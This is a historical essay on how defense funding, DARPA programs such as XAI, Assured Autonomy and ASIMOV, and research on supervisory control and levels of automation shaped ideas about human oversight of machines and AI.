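Two of the three applications kept a person in charge. The pilot's associate would answer a pilot's requests, and the battle manager would make recommendations to officers. This suited a military hierarchy, since an air force is unlikely to buy software that has authority over its pilots. It also suited the technology, which nobody could have trusted to fly a mission alone. The land vehicle, however, had no one aboard and was supposed to change its own route when it met something unexpected. Since the same agency wanted both an assistant and an autonomous machine, in the same program and for the same kind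 of customer, military sponsorship alone can't explain a preference for either.

Most of this account depends on a history that DARPA commissioned, which is a reason for suspicion. Roland describes the arrangement in his preface. Stephen Squires, the office director who oversaw the commission, wanted the historians to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues and to write the story as they saw it. DARPA's agents demanded an acceptable manuscript, but Duke University, the historians' employer, would promise only their best effort. A later director, Howard Frank, withdrew support, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

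The book concludes that the program failed at its central aim, so flattery doesn't seem to be its main problem. Limited access to sources is a bigger one. DARPA never gave the authors all the files they asked for, and they found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. The veterans they interviewed were keen to discuss technology but reluctant to discuss people and politics. As a result, the book is strong on what managers promised the services but weaker on what researchers came to take for granted.

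### From air defense to people as components

Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996) examines what researchers took for granted. Edwards starts with SAGE, whose designers turned the defense of a continent against bombers into an information problem: collecting radar data, sending it over telephone lines, combining it in a computer and showing the result to someone who could act. SAGE was already out of date when it began operating in 1958, because it couldn't stop ballistic missiles. Edwards therefore considers the picture behind it more important than the hardware. People could now imagine the whole world as one technical system, enclosed and visible from a console, which is the "closed world" of his title.

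SAGE needed operators to do what the computer couldn't and officers to make decisions based on what it displayed. To include these people in the system, a designer has to describe them in the same terms as the equipment, as parts that receive information, process it and pass it on with some delay and some errors. Psychologists had practice in this from studying how well people could use military equipment during the Second World War. Edwards calls the way of thinking that developed from such work "cyborg discourse", in which a human mind is a node in a hierarchical command network.

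The last step in the argument is that if a mind is an information processor at a node, it makes sense to build a machine that could do the same job, and ARPA was willing to pay for the attempt. According to Haigh's summary, Edwards thought that under ARPA's influence AI became part of the hopeless effort to enclose the United States in a bubble of high technology, and that concerns about command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing.

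Military patronage could have shaped researchers' assumptions without a program manager telling them what to think, so testimony about freedom in the laboratory doesn't refute its influence. Licklider's career also fits this account well. He worked in a Harvard psychoacoustics laboratory during the war, then on air defense displays, then on a generalized version of SAGE, and finally at the office that funded AI.

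Licklider is the best-documented link between the SAGE air defense system and the funding of AI, but he objected to the kind of system Edwards describes, in which people serve as parts. He wanted to keep the commander's role and give it to scientists. IBM used SAGE differently when it built Sabre, the American Airlines reservation network, whose users all followed one fixed procedure. Engineers copied SAGE's consoles and networks in both cases, but their ideas of who was in charge differed.

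Treating people as components was not unique to the military. Licklider called the study of his own working hours a "time-and-motion" analysis, a term from factory management, where engineers had timed workers' movements for decades. Edwards may well be right that Cold War projects made this view of people more common in computing, but it is much harder to show that computing would have lacked it without them.

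### Boondogglers and an indulgent master

Haigh takes nearly the opposite view and is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Marvin Minsky reportedly claimed that Defense Department money corrupted research less than money from the Commerce or Education Departments would have. John McCarthy had a communist upbringing and visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s, which makes him an unlikely Pentagon loyalist. Haigh also cites historians who disagree with him. Johnnie Penn argues that the label "good old-fashioned AI" hides the military side of the early work, and Yarden Katz sees AI as having served militarism continuously, even as its techniques changed.

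Haigh's examples mostly concern motives, and they are good evidence that the founders had their own purposes. But a person can despise a sponsor and still share its view of how minds and organizations work. Like the Navy's oceanographers, the founders also had reason to remember themselves as having outwitted their sponsor.

Philip Agre is a more useful witness because he had less to gain from that story. He earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988, came to think that the field was misguided, and became a social scientist. A foundation that existed to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate school. Scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory largely ran its fellowships, and the fellows had to sit through lunchtime speeches by the nuclear physicist Edward Teller. But the foundation knowingly supported students who opposed militarism, and Agre read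 a good deal of phenomenology and literary theory while it, and later ARPA, funded him. He wrote that if AI was a servant of the military in those decades, it had a "wildly indulgent master".

Haigh quotes that line to support his own view, and it does support him as a description of daily life in the laboratory. But Agre's explanation of the indulgence is closer to that of Edwards, whose idea of the closed world he accepted. Agre thought that broad topics such as planning, learning, vision and problem-solving worked as a kind of boundary between the laboratory and its funders. Students saw each topic as an open intellectual problem and felt free to attack it as they liked, while a program officer could easily explain its relevance to military strategy. In Agre's account, the research fit the military's general outlook so well that nobody needed to give orders.

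Agre's account supports both sides, but it doesn't show where the agreement came from. Sponsors may have taught researchers a military outlook, or picked researchers who already had it, or both groups may have learned it in the same wartime laboratories. Broad topics such as planning and vision would also have suited many other sponsors, including manufacturers. Agre wrote that research went on for over twenty years with remarkably little detailed oversight, which is hard to reconcile with Heilmeier's demands for milestones. As a student on a fellowship, he would have seen little of that paperwork. He had also broken with the field, which gave him a reason to find hidden assumptions in it, just as the founders had a reason to remember their independence.

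His account suggests looking next at how sponsors described their topics. If the topic was what connected sponsor and researcher, those descriptions could matter more than how closely the sponsor watched the work.

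## What defense funding calls ask for

A *funding call* is a published invitation for research proposals that describes the topics a sponsor will fund. If the Pentagon wanted AI researchers to adopt a particular view of control, its calls would be an obvious place to describe it. Widder and colleagues studied the calls that the Defense Department issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 documents from the government's grants website, narrowed them to the 9,292 that came from the department, and kept the 7,187 that were PDFs. Most of the non-PDF files were things like budget forms and worksheets.

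They used software to decide which of these to read. A search engine found keywords. They identified programs that the department reissues by clustering calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year. A topic model, which sorts text by the words that tend to occur together, divided passages among 40 themes. They judged that fewer themes would be too broad and more would be too narrow to recognize.

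The paper cites about 35 documents, or half of one percent of the collection. Widder and colleagues call their reading indicative, and they didn't count how often an assumption appears. Their examples therefore show that an idea appears in some calls, but not that it is typical. They also didn't study which proposals won or what the winners did with the money. The paper is openly critical of US militarism, although defense money partly supports the work of co-author Sireesh Gururaja.

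### Basic research with a military purpose

To see how calls changed over time, the researchers followed three series that the department classifies as basic research. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) picks new topics every year, mostly in science and engineering. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports individual professors, and the Minerva Research Initiative funds social science.

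The fellowship's call for 2024 invites "blue sky" research, in bold type, and defines basic research as study with no specific application in mind. But it also requires the work to be "related to long-term national security needs", and the program aims to train students for the defense workforce. Other calls are more explicit about military uses. An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. Another, for basic research on networks of battlefield devices, requests systems that operate faster than people can, which would leave little time for anyone to approve each action. That call also offers a route to later funding for applied work.

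Widder and colleagues infer that applicants improve their chances by tying a proposal to the department's objectives. That is probably right, but confirming it would require comparing successful and rejected proposals. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) cite the study in *The implicated scientist* as part of a longer argument that military agencies influence the AI research agenda through their funding. The calls alone can't show that influence, because they only record what the agencies hoped for.

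A preference for military relevance is also weak evidence that defense funding shaped the field's assumptions about control. The National Institutes of Health similarly expects applicants to explain why their work matters for health. Most computer scientists could connect their research to "long-term national security needs" in a paragraph without changing the research, much as they could under the "potential relationship" test that Congress adopted in 1970. To shape the field's assumptions, a call would have to require researchers to build military ideas of control into their work.

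### "One small problem"

The study's best possible explanation of how this could happen is a pattern of argument that Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". The writer of a funding call praises an existing method, notes that it fails under realistic conditions, and makes that failure the research topic. In a military agency's call, those conditions tend to be military.

A 2011 MURI topic objected that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people, and asked for methods that could model deception and handle imperfect information. A 2015 topic criticized game theory for assuming a stable environment. A 2021 call discussed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It acknowledged the method's dramatic success at chess and Go but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems.

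This would let a sponsor redirect research without giving anyone orders. A game theorist who answers the 2011 call keeps the same mathematics and adds an opponent who lies, and that opponent may stay in the theory after the grant ends. But academics justify new research in much the same way in the introductions to their papers. Behavioral economists had complained for decades about models that treat people as emotionless geniuses, and deception is useful in poker as well as in war. A historian who wanted to show that these calls were the source of an adversarial assumption would need to find researchers who adopted it only after they were funded.

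### Who was leading whom

Much of the study's evidence suggests that the Pentagon followed academic trends. Widder and colleagues found that techniques appeared in funding calls shortly after they became prominent among researchers. A 2017 call referred to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A 2024 call was entirely about generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. Researchers had introduced these in 2014. In successive versions of a 2013 Minerva call, the phrase "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time.

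Control theory, the mathematics of using feedback to keep a system on course, was prominent in the MURI calls of the late 2000s but faded around 2012, when big data and network science took over. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that military sponsors keep control at the center of research. Control theory is a set of methods for things like autopilots and thermostats, while command and control is a way of organizing people, so the military could lose interest in control theory and remain just as committed to command and control.

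The change in the fellowship's neuroscience topic is more telling, because a fashion in research displaced a plainly military need. In 2016 the topic was largely about how to keep soldiers thinking clearly when they lacked sleep or had too much data, and how brain-machine interfaces might help them recover from brain injuries. In later years the concern about too much data remained, but most of the topic was about what the brain could contribute to AI, and the interfaces were now meant to connect soldiers to AI systems.

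Some defense offices tried to steer researchers away from deep learning, but the field pursued it anyway. According to Widder and colleagues, funding calls treated it as wholly unsuitable for military problems until about 2020. A 2018 MURI topic referred to its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it. By then it had dominated much of AI research for years. This can't have been the policy of the whole department, however. In 2016 DARPA had announced a program to pursue several approaches to explaining deep learning because the technique was so prominent.

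The Pentagon, then, mostly followed academics on techniques. The calls show less clearly who led on purposes, since the department kept wanting machines that could watch an area, recognize what was happening and cope with an enemy, whichever method was in fashion. Widder and colleagues describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which each side recruits the other for its own agenda. The two sides also overlap, because many DARPA program managers come from universities for a few years and then go back. When such a manager writes a call, it is hard to tell whether its assumptions are the sponsor's or the field's.

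### The person in the picture

To study military applications, the researchers searched the collection for DARPA documents that mention AI. They found 101, including calls from March 2010 to June 2023, and read some of them closely. Two of those concern similar surveillance work but give people different jobs.

In 2010 DARPA wanted a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles and possibly other platforms. It would recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. A person would tell the camera what to look for, and it would text them when something interesting happened and explain its reasoning by showing the relevant stretch of video. In 2022 DARPA asked for a system that would learn new concepts by working with a human analyst. The person's role was now to teach the system, a change that Widder and colleagues think may reflect the limits of the earlier approach.

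In another call from 2022, DARPA sought more trustworthy autonomous systems, partly to reduce the mental effort soldiers spend operating and supervising them. DARPA was treating human supervision as a burden. Widder and colleagues suspect that talk of "human-machine teaming" reassures people that humans will stay in control while making way for more automation. They may be right, but the wording of a call doesn't show whether its writers meant the reassurance sincerely. Still, the calls make it hard to identify a single military view of the human's role.

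### Explainable AI

DARPA has also run programs mainly about how people can trust or check AI systems. Its call *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, issued in August 2016, set out a four-year program to start in May 2017. The call offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants, so a collection drawn from the grants website could easily underrepresent programs of this kind.

The most accurate machine-learning methods were often the hardest to understand, but DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and doubting it when it isn't. The call described an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pursue an algorithm's recommendation, and a test operator watching a new autonomous system to decide how to use it on future missions.

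The analyst is close to a human in the loop, since the recommendation has no effect until the analyst acts on it. The operator does most of the overseeing in advance, and the machine may later act alone. Both depend on explanations, and DARPA planned to measure whether explanations helped people do their tasks. Its goals ranged from explaining a single decision, the easiest, to letting a user find and correct the system's mistakes, the hardest, which DARPA thought beyond most existing techniques. DARPA also set aside a separate part of the program for the psychology of explanation.

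All of this also applies outside the military. A doctor who gets a recommendation from a diagnostic program is in much the same position as the analyst. The oldest work that DARPA cited, from 1975, was by Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who were developing a program to advise doctors on infections. DARPA also pointed to recent academic methods, including one by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that explains a model by observing how its outputs change with its inputs. Defense money may have paid for some of these academic papers, however. DARPA's list of possible test environments included a simulator for supervising unmanned vehicles and a toolkit from OpenAI, which was then less than a year old.

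Later civilian research kept the assumption only in part. Designers of medical and financial software still try to explain individual decisions to the people who depend on them. But much of the interpretability research at AI companies is meant for specialists who examine a model's internal workings to learn what it is doing, and who may worry that its own explanations are false. DARPA's user had to guard against the machine's mistakes, but nothing in the call suggested that the machine might be trying to mislead anyone.

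### Assured Autonomy

A year later, the same DARPA office started a program that relied much less on people. In announcing it, DARPA (2017) explained that existing safety standards were mainly for human-in-the-loop systems and assumed that a machine would not keep learning after its release. Self-driving cars and drones broke both assumptions. Physical trials could instead show that an autonomous system was at least as safe as the human-operated one it replaced, but this could take decades. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for applicants, the program's manager, Neema (2017), cited a RAND estimate for cars of 11 billion miles of driving, over 500 years, at a cost of $6 billion.

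The proposed solution was *continual assurance*. DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines this as judging provisionally, at the design stage, that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitoring and updating that judgment while the system runs. Engineers already wrote assurance cases, which are structured arguments that lead from test results and other evidence to a claim of safety. Neema wanted software that could recalculate such a case during operation. Other software, called monitors and guards, would enforce safety limits and detect when conditions no longer resembled those in the training data. He also hoped to reduce the usual 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials by a factor of 1,000.

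The announcement did give people a role, repeating a Pentagon advisory board's advice that operators must be able to tell whether a system is working reliably and that someone or something must be able to act if it isn't. But the briefing divided the program into design tools, run-time monitoring, assurance cases and test platforms, none of which was mainly about the operator. Software would do most of the job that a human on the loop does in other designs. The claim that defense money gave AI its watching supervisor needs to account for DARPA's funding of work to automate that role.

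The briefing's stated goal was to guarantee safety "in adversarial environments". Its main example was an unmanned ship that follows another vessel and learns its evasive tactics while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions. The example is military, but the collision rules also apply to cargo ships. The adversary in the example is the other vessel, whereas in AI control it can be the system being controlled. A separate DARPA program dealt with attacks on machine learning.

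The plan was for three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, from 2018 to 2022. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists one of the contracts, a May 2018 award to HRL Laboratories in California worth about $10 million at the start and up to $12.6 million in all. It records 34 bids. Most of the bidders presumably lost, but they had all spent time describing their research in DARPA's terms, so a call could affect how people think about a problem even if they never receive funding.

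Automatic guards are also common in civilian engineering. Trains and nuclear reactors had them long before this program, and DARPA took some of its motivation from civilian cars. AI companies now use software to monitor AI agents, but the similarity alone doesn't show that they got the idea from DARPA.

### ASIMOV

The military element is much clearer in DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call issued in January for a 24-month program. The program aimed to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would behave in it. DARPA chose weapons because it considered them the hardest case.

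Applicants had to break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a computer could measure in a simulated battle. These might include whether a weapon followed the rules of engagement, how much collateral damage it risked, and whether it could disengage. The weapon would then get an Autonomy Readiness Level (ARL) for each principle, such as "Equitable ARL8". An ARL ranks how ready a system is for a task, not how autonomous it is. DARPA modeled ARLs on technology readiness levels, which came from NASA, a civilian agency.

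DARPA also wanted the scores to be repeatable. In the call's worked example, 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same score, a repeatability of 60%. The target was 68% in the first year and 95% in the second. Repeatability mostly measures consistency, so a repeatable test could still give the same wrong answer every time.

The human's main role comes before the fighting. The call made adherence to the "commander's intent" a key part of the program. By that standard, a good weapon does what its commander wanted, within the law and the rules of engagement, when nobody is there to ask. An outside group would advise on ethics and law. Commander's intent is a more specifically military idea than anything in the other two programs. Companies also want AI systems to do what their users intend, but they don't usually rank users by command.

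In December 2024, DARPA named six companies, including Lockheed Martin, and the University of New South Wales as contractors (DARPA, 2024). The university's researchers were to work with colleagues at Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). CoVar, one of the companies, received an $8 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*.

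Unlike the MURI calls that followed academic fashion, ASIMOV was openly meant to set a direction. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, hoped to lead a national conversation about the ethics of autonomous weapons, though he admitted that nobody knew whether the project was possible. DARPA planned to release the tools publicly and expected the approach to influence work on autonomy in general. If a civilian test for delivery robots someday scored obedience to the commander's intent, that criterion would be easy to trace to the Pentagon, but it is too early to know whether anything like this will happen.

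### Calls in 2026

DARPA's calls in 2026 range from battlefield topics to open invitations. Granted's *DARPA & Defense*, a news page about funding opportunities, lists ten topics that closed on October 21, all from federal small-business research programs, and describes them together as one battlefield.

Granted also reports that DARPA's Defense Sciences Office will accept proposals on a rolling basis until August 2027, with a 30-day route to an award for projects of up to $2 million. Researchers bring many of the ideas to an office-wide call like this, so one can learn little from its text about where a funded idea came from.

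## Where levels of autonomy came from

The best-known scale for ranking how much a machine decides without a person comes from a review of underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) surveyed what engineers and psychologists knew about *teleoperators*, machines with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank worked at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory under Navy contract N00014-77-C-0256. Their review lists ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, which they called levels of automation. Later writers often called them levels of autonomy.

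### Ten ways to divide a decision

The table paraphrases the list and applies it to an invented case. A submersible has found a lost instrument on the seabed, and either the operator or the computer has to choose where the arm should grip it.

| Level | Who does what | The lost instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything, and the computer only carries it out | The operator studies the video and orders the arm to grip the handle |
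| 2 | The computer lists options | It lists the handle, the frame and a lifting ring |
| 3 | The computer lists options and recommends one | It recommends the frame |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, which the person may or may not carry out | It picks the frame, and the operator decides whether to grip it |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The arm waits for the operator's approval |
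| 6 | The computer picks an action and leaves the person time to stop it | The arm will grip the frame in 30 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | The computer acts and must then report | The arm grips the frame, and the operator gets a message |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if asked | The operator has to ask what happened |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to | The operator may never hear about it |
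| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | It may leave the instrument where it is, and may not mention it |

The biggest practical difference is between levels 5 and 6, which differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the link to the ship fails just after the computer has chosen the frame, the arm stays still at level 5 (a human in the loop) until someone restores the link, while at level 6 (a human on the loop) it grips the frame after 30 seconds. Which is safer depends on whether a bad grip or a long wait would do more harm.

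From level 7 upward, the computer always acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator finds out. The list therefore ranks both who makes the decision and how much the operator knows. No level describes a computer that asks for approval before every grip but shows the operator a misleading picture of the seabed.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the list to apply to a single step in a task. The same vehicle could hold its depth at level 8, because operators don't want a report of every small correction, but cut a cable only at level 5. Many later users assigned one level to an entire machine, and critics have objected to that ever since.

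### What the Navy wanted

The ten levels don't involve an enemy or a chain of command. *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible* (Bosse and Heckman, 1980) shows the Navy's reasons for supporting the research more clearly. Bosse and Heckman were engineers at the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, which worked with Sheridan on ONR-sponsored research. The center wanted a submersible with a mechanical arm and no cable to the ship. A cable slows the vehicle, can tangle, and needs a crew and machinery to handle it. But without a cable, the vehicle has to communicate by sound, which carries very little data through water.

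Supervisory control was a way around this. The operator sets goals and monitors, and a computer on the vehicle works out the details. For example, the operator of the Navy's test vehicle could choose a search pattern of parallel tracks, and the onboard computer would steer by comparing the planned heading and depth with measurements. The operator's computer had to exchange only occasional short messages with the vehicle. Bosse and Heckman wrote that the lower data rate was the main reason to adopt supervisory control.

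The Navy planned to use the techniques for search, recovery and rescue at sea. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), a report on a supervisory control system, opens with a famous recovery the Navy could learn from. In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb off Palomares, Spain, and it came to rest on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, still attached to its parachute. The crewed submersible *Alvin* became entangled while trying to mark the bomb. After getting free, it kept its distance while a remotely operated vehicle made the attachments used to raise the bomb.

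The San Diego center had done military work, dealing with a lost nuclear weapon and building a vehicle to neutralize mines. But the US Geological Survey, a civilian agency, paid for the cable-free test vehicle because it wanted a cheaper way to inspect offshore oil and gas equipment. American waters had about 7,000 miles of pipeline and the Gulf of Mexico had more than 3,000 structures, all of which needed routine inspection. The case fits Licklider's view that military and civilian needs look alike when grouped into large enough blocks.

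ONR's Engineering Psychology Programs also paid a California company, Perceptronics, for work on a command language for supervising a mechanical arm, reported in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980). ONR was therefore pursuing supervisory control as a topic of its own, beyond one laboratory's work. Whether anyone in the Navy wanted a ranking is less clear. Sheridan and Verplank emphasize in their abstract how the operator's control varies with the "degree of automation", so the ranking suited the project, but it may have been the researchers' own way of organizing the subject.

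### The Moon, Mars and a mechanical arm

Sheridan had been working on supervisory control for more than a decade before the 1978 review, starting with the remote operation of machines in space. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan considered how someone on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon or Mars. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back. For Mars, they gave a minimum delay of 188 seconds, but that is about the one-way time when the planet is closest, so the round trip takes at least six minutes. People facing such delays tend to make a small move, wait to see the result, and then make another.

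The total time is then roughly the moving time plus the number of moves multiplied by the delay. For a task that needs 12 moves, the operator waits about 31 seconds in all for an arm on the Moon and at least 72 minutes for one on Mars. If the arm's computer can carry out the same task from three larger commands, the minimum wait for Mars falls to about 18 minutes. Ferrell and Sheridan wanted to give the machine some autonomy so that the operator could send fewer commands.

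They described a system with three feedback loops. A computer at the distant site uses its own sensors to reach a short-range goal. The operator sets those goals from time to time and takes over when necessary. The operator also has a local computer that can simulate the distant machine and predict what it will do without waiting for a signal.

Their case for keeping a person involved was partly mathematical. In one example, an arm on a ten-by-ten grid has to move block A, but block B is in the way. The jaws can be open or closed, and the jaws and each block can be in any of 100 positions. That gives 2 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two million, arrangements for the computer to search. If a person tells the computer to move B first and then A, it can solve two problems of 20,000 arrangements each. The human supervisor's role was to make the problem small enough for a 1960s computer, and faster computers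 have since weakened that argument.

Ferrell and Sheridan credited researchers at the Case Institute of Technology with the first computer-run arm under human supervision. It was meant to let a quadriplegic person handle objects such as tableware. They also mentioned uses in industry and laboratories, and their own experiments used a type of arm common in nuclear laboratories.

Both civilian and military sources funded their work. NASA's records list a NASA grant for their conference paper *Supervisory control of manipulation* (1967), but the Air Force paid for one of the main experiments in their article, by their student Simon McCandlish. In the Air Force version of *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), McCandlish wrote that the long-term aim was a model of how a person "commands and controls" an information system that has automatic routines.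 His sponsor, part of the division that developed the Air Force's command-and-control systems, wanted future information systems to train their own operators. McCandlish used a mechanical arm because he thought it had the typical features of such a system and was simple enough for a laboratory.

This is the most direct link between supervisory control and command and control. In the experiment, operators used knobs and switches to guide a pair of simulated fingers on a screen, pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could call on automatic routines to grasp the block, find the hole, and lower and release the block. The routines made the task less demanding but saved little time, and operators tended to want to watch them run to reassure themselves that nothing was going wrong. The phrase "commands and controls" may have been included mainly to suit the sponsor, since the space version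 of the research drew on the same experiment without it.

Hill and Bliss also graded automation. At the Stanford Research Institute, they built a remote-control system with supervisory control "at three increasingly automatic levels" and tested it with and without a three-second delay.

NASA's plans for a nuclear rocket had supported much of the work on teleoperators in the 1960s. After that program ended, space teleoperation received little money through the 1970s. The MIT researchers therefore had a practical reason to apply the same ideas underwater, where the Navy and Sea Grant, a civilian federal program for marine research, would pay for the work.

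Sea Grant paid for the hardware and software of SUPERMAN, a system built by Brooks, another of Sheridan's students, and ONR paid for the experiments and some of the theory. An operator could teach a robot arm a routine and then let the computer repeat it. In one routine, the arm turned a nut half a turn and pulled. If it met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Brooks found that supervisory control improved on every kind of manual control he tested except one, in which the operator moved a matching arm and could feel the forces on it. The tests were done with a clear view and no delay, so supervisory control could be useful even when communication was good.

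He and Sheridan described the operator as a supervisor who plans, teaches, monitors, corrects and trusts a subordinate. This relationship resembles a workshop at least as much as a military hierarchy, since officers don't usually teach soldiers by physically guiding their arms. They also wanted a vehicle that lost contact to be able to continue, stop or return to the surface. This is close to the invented "silence rule" for Navy submersibles, but the report had two sponsors, so nobody could say which one paid for the idea.

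### Fitts's list

Researchers were already studying how to divide work between people and machines before supervisory control. Fitts led ten psychologists who were planning research for air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), listed things that people did better than the machines of the time, including detection, perception, improvisation and induction (drawing general conclusions from particular cases). It listed machines as better at speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction (working out what follows from given rules) and doing several things at once.

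Fitts's list assigns whole kinds of work to either the human or the machine. A designer following it would give routine calculation to the computer and improvisation to the controller. Sheridan and Verplank's levels apply to decisions in which both the human and the computer take part.

The study's funding was formally civilian, provided by the Air Navigation Development Board through a contract between the Civil Aeronautics Administration and the National Academy of Sciences. But the board also served the armed forces, and two of the ten psychologists worked at Air Force laboratories. Fitts had led the psychology branch that the Army Air Forces set up at Wright Field in 1945, the first military unit of its kind in the United States. Still, the study was about how to get airplanes onto a runway quickly without collisions, a problem airlines cared about as much as the Air Force did.

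The foreword contains some of the best evidence for the weak form of the claim about military influence. Morris Viteles, an industrial psychologist who chaired the committee behind the study, wrote that psychologists had long tried to fit workers to machines but in the past decade had increasingly tried to fit machines to workers, "primarily in response to military requirements". He added that industrial psychologists already knew the principle but that it had been consistently neglected. Viteles was describing his own field as the change happened, and in his account military demand made an existing idea more prominent.

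Fitts and his colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines fail. They wanted engineers to consider having machines monitor people instead and prevent dangerous mistakes. Viteles expected some readers to disagree and called for research to settle the matter. The military may have taught engineers to expect operators to stay vigilant, but some of the psychologists it had employed were already warning against that assumption in 1951.

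### From submersibles to cars

In a 2000 paper supported by NASA grants, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the revision of the scale that most later researchers use. They divided a task into four parts, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a submersible could analyze sonar images with hardly any help but leave its operator to choose where to grip. This partly solved the problem of giving a whole machine one number, though many people continued to quote only the ten levels.

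Civilian aviation also adopted the idea. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, includes a table of levels of automation.

The Pentagon's drone roadmaps of the early 2000s used a different ten-step scale, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, that ran from remotely guided aircraft to fully autonomous swarms. The steps in between reflected what an aircraft could handle, such as a fault or a change of route, and how well it could coordinate with others. An aircraft can rank high on that scale and still need permission to fire. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap had four levels, from human-operated to fully autonomous, which were closer in concept to Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

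The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, started a working group on autonomy levels for unmanned systems in 2003. Its framework rated a system by its independence from people and the difficulty of its mission and environment. A robot that crosses a forest unaided would therefore rank higher than one that crosses an empty parking lot unaided. The Defense Department and its contractors took part in the group, so NIST's civilian status is weak evidence that the framework was free of military influence.

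The levels best known to the public, those for cars, have a more clearly civilian history. In 2012 Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. The report defined five categories, from a driver who does everything to full automation, to establish what a driver could legally stop doing as the car did more. The US road safety agency published its own five levels in 2013. In 2014 SAE International, an engineering society, issued the standard J3016, which built on the German categories and added a level for cars that can drive themselves anywhere. The US agency adopted SAE's version in 2016.

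SAE's levels run from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. At level 4 no one has to be ready to take over under those conditions, and at level 5 the car isn't limited to those conditions. The levels define who is responsible for driving and don't require a person to approve each decision. Fitts's doubt also applies to level 3, which depends on a person who has stopped paying attention and must quickly start again.

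A legal question about drivers explains these steps without reference to submersibles. The engineers and lawyers may still have known about the older scales, which were familiar in human-factors research by then, so the German categories were not necessarily invented independently.

### Do the levels help anyone design a machine?

In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, it argued that the levels focused designers on the computer instead of on how people and computers work together. A system also performs many functions at once. Some may need a person's approval while others don't, and the mix can change during a mission. The task force proposed that designers ask which people and machines make which decisions, how this changes during the mission,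 and what they give up with each choice.

In 2012, a German road agency published levels of automation for cars, while the Pentagon's advisers wanted to get rid of levels of autonomy. Military demand alone does not easily explain why levels were popular after 2012.

Human-factors researchers had a similar argument. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* with a paper on the assumptions behind levels-of-automation frameworks. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. In twenty years of work with realistic simulators of complex industrial processes, they had found that human-factors models were of little use in predicting how well people would perform. They wanted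 researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems designers face.

Another objection is that a single scale of autonomy treats control as a fixed quantity, so the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample, because they work automatically and give the driver more control over where the car goes.

The defenders can point to experiments in which the level made a difference. Kaber himself had run one with Mica Endsley. Their 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared different ways of dividing a changing control task between a person and a computer. Automating the physical execution of the task helped most while everything worked, but people who no longer did that part themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. When the computer chose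 among the options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This last result is hard to reconcile with a simple ladder of levels, since the middle was worse than both ends.

Endsley replied in the same journal that the level of automation remains a key part of designing autonomous systems, alongside other choices such as when control should pass between person and machine. Broader evidence also supports her. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, but worsened performance when the automation failed.

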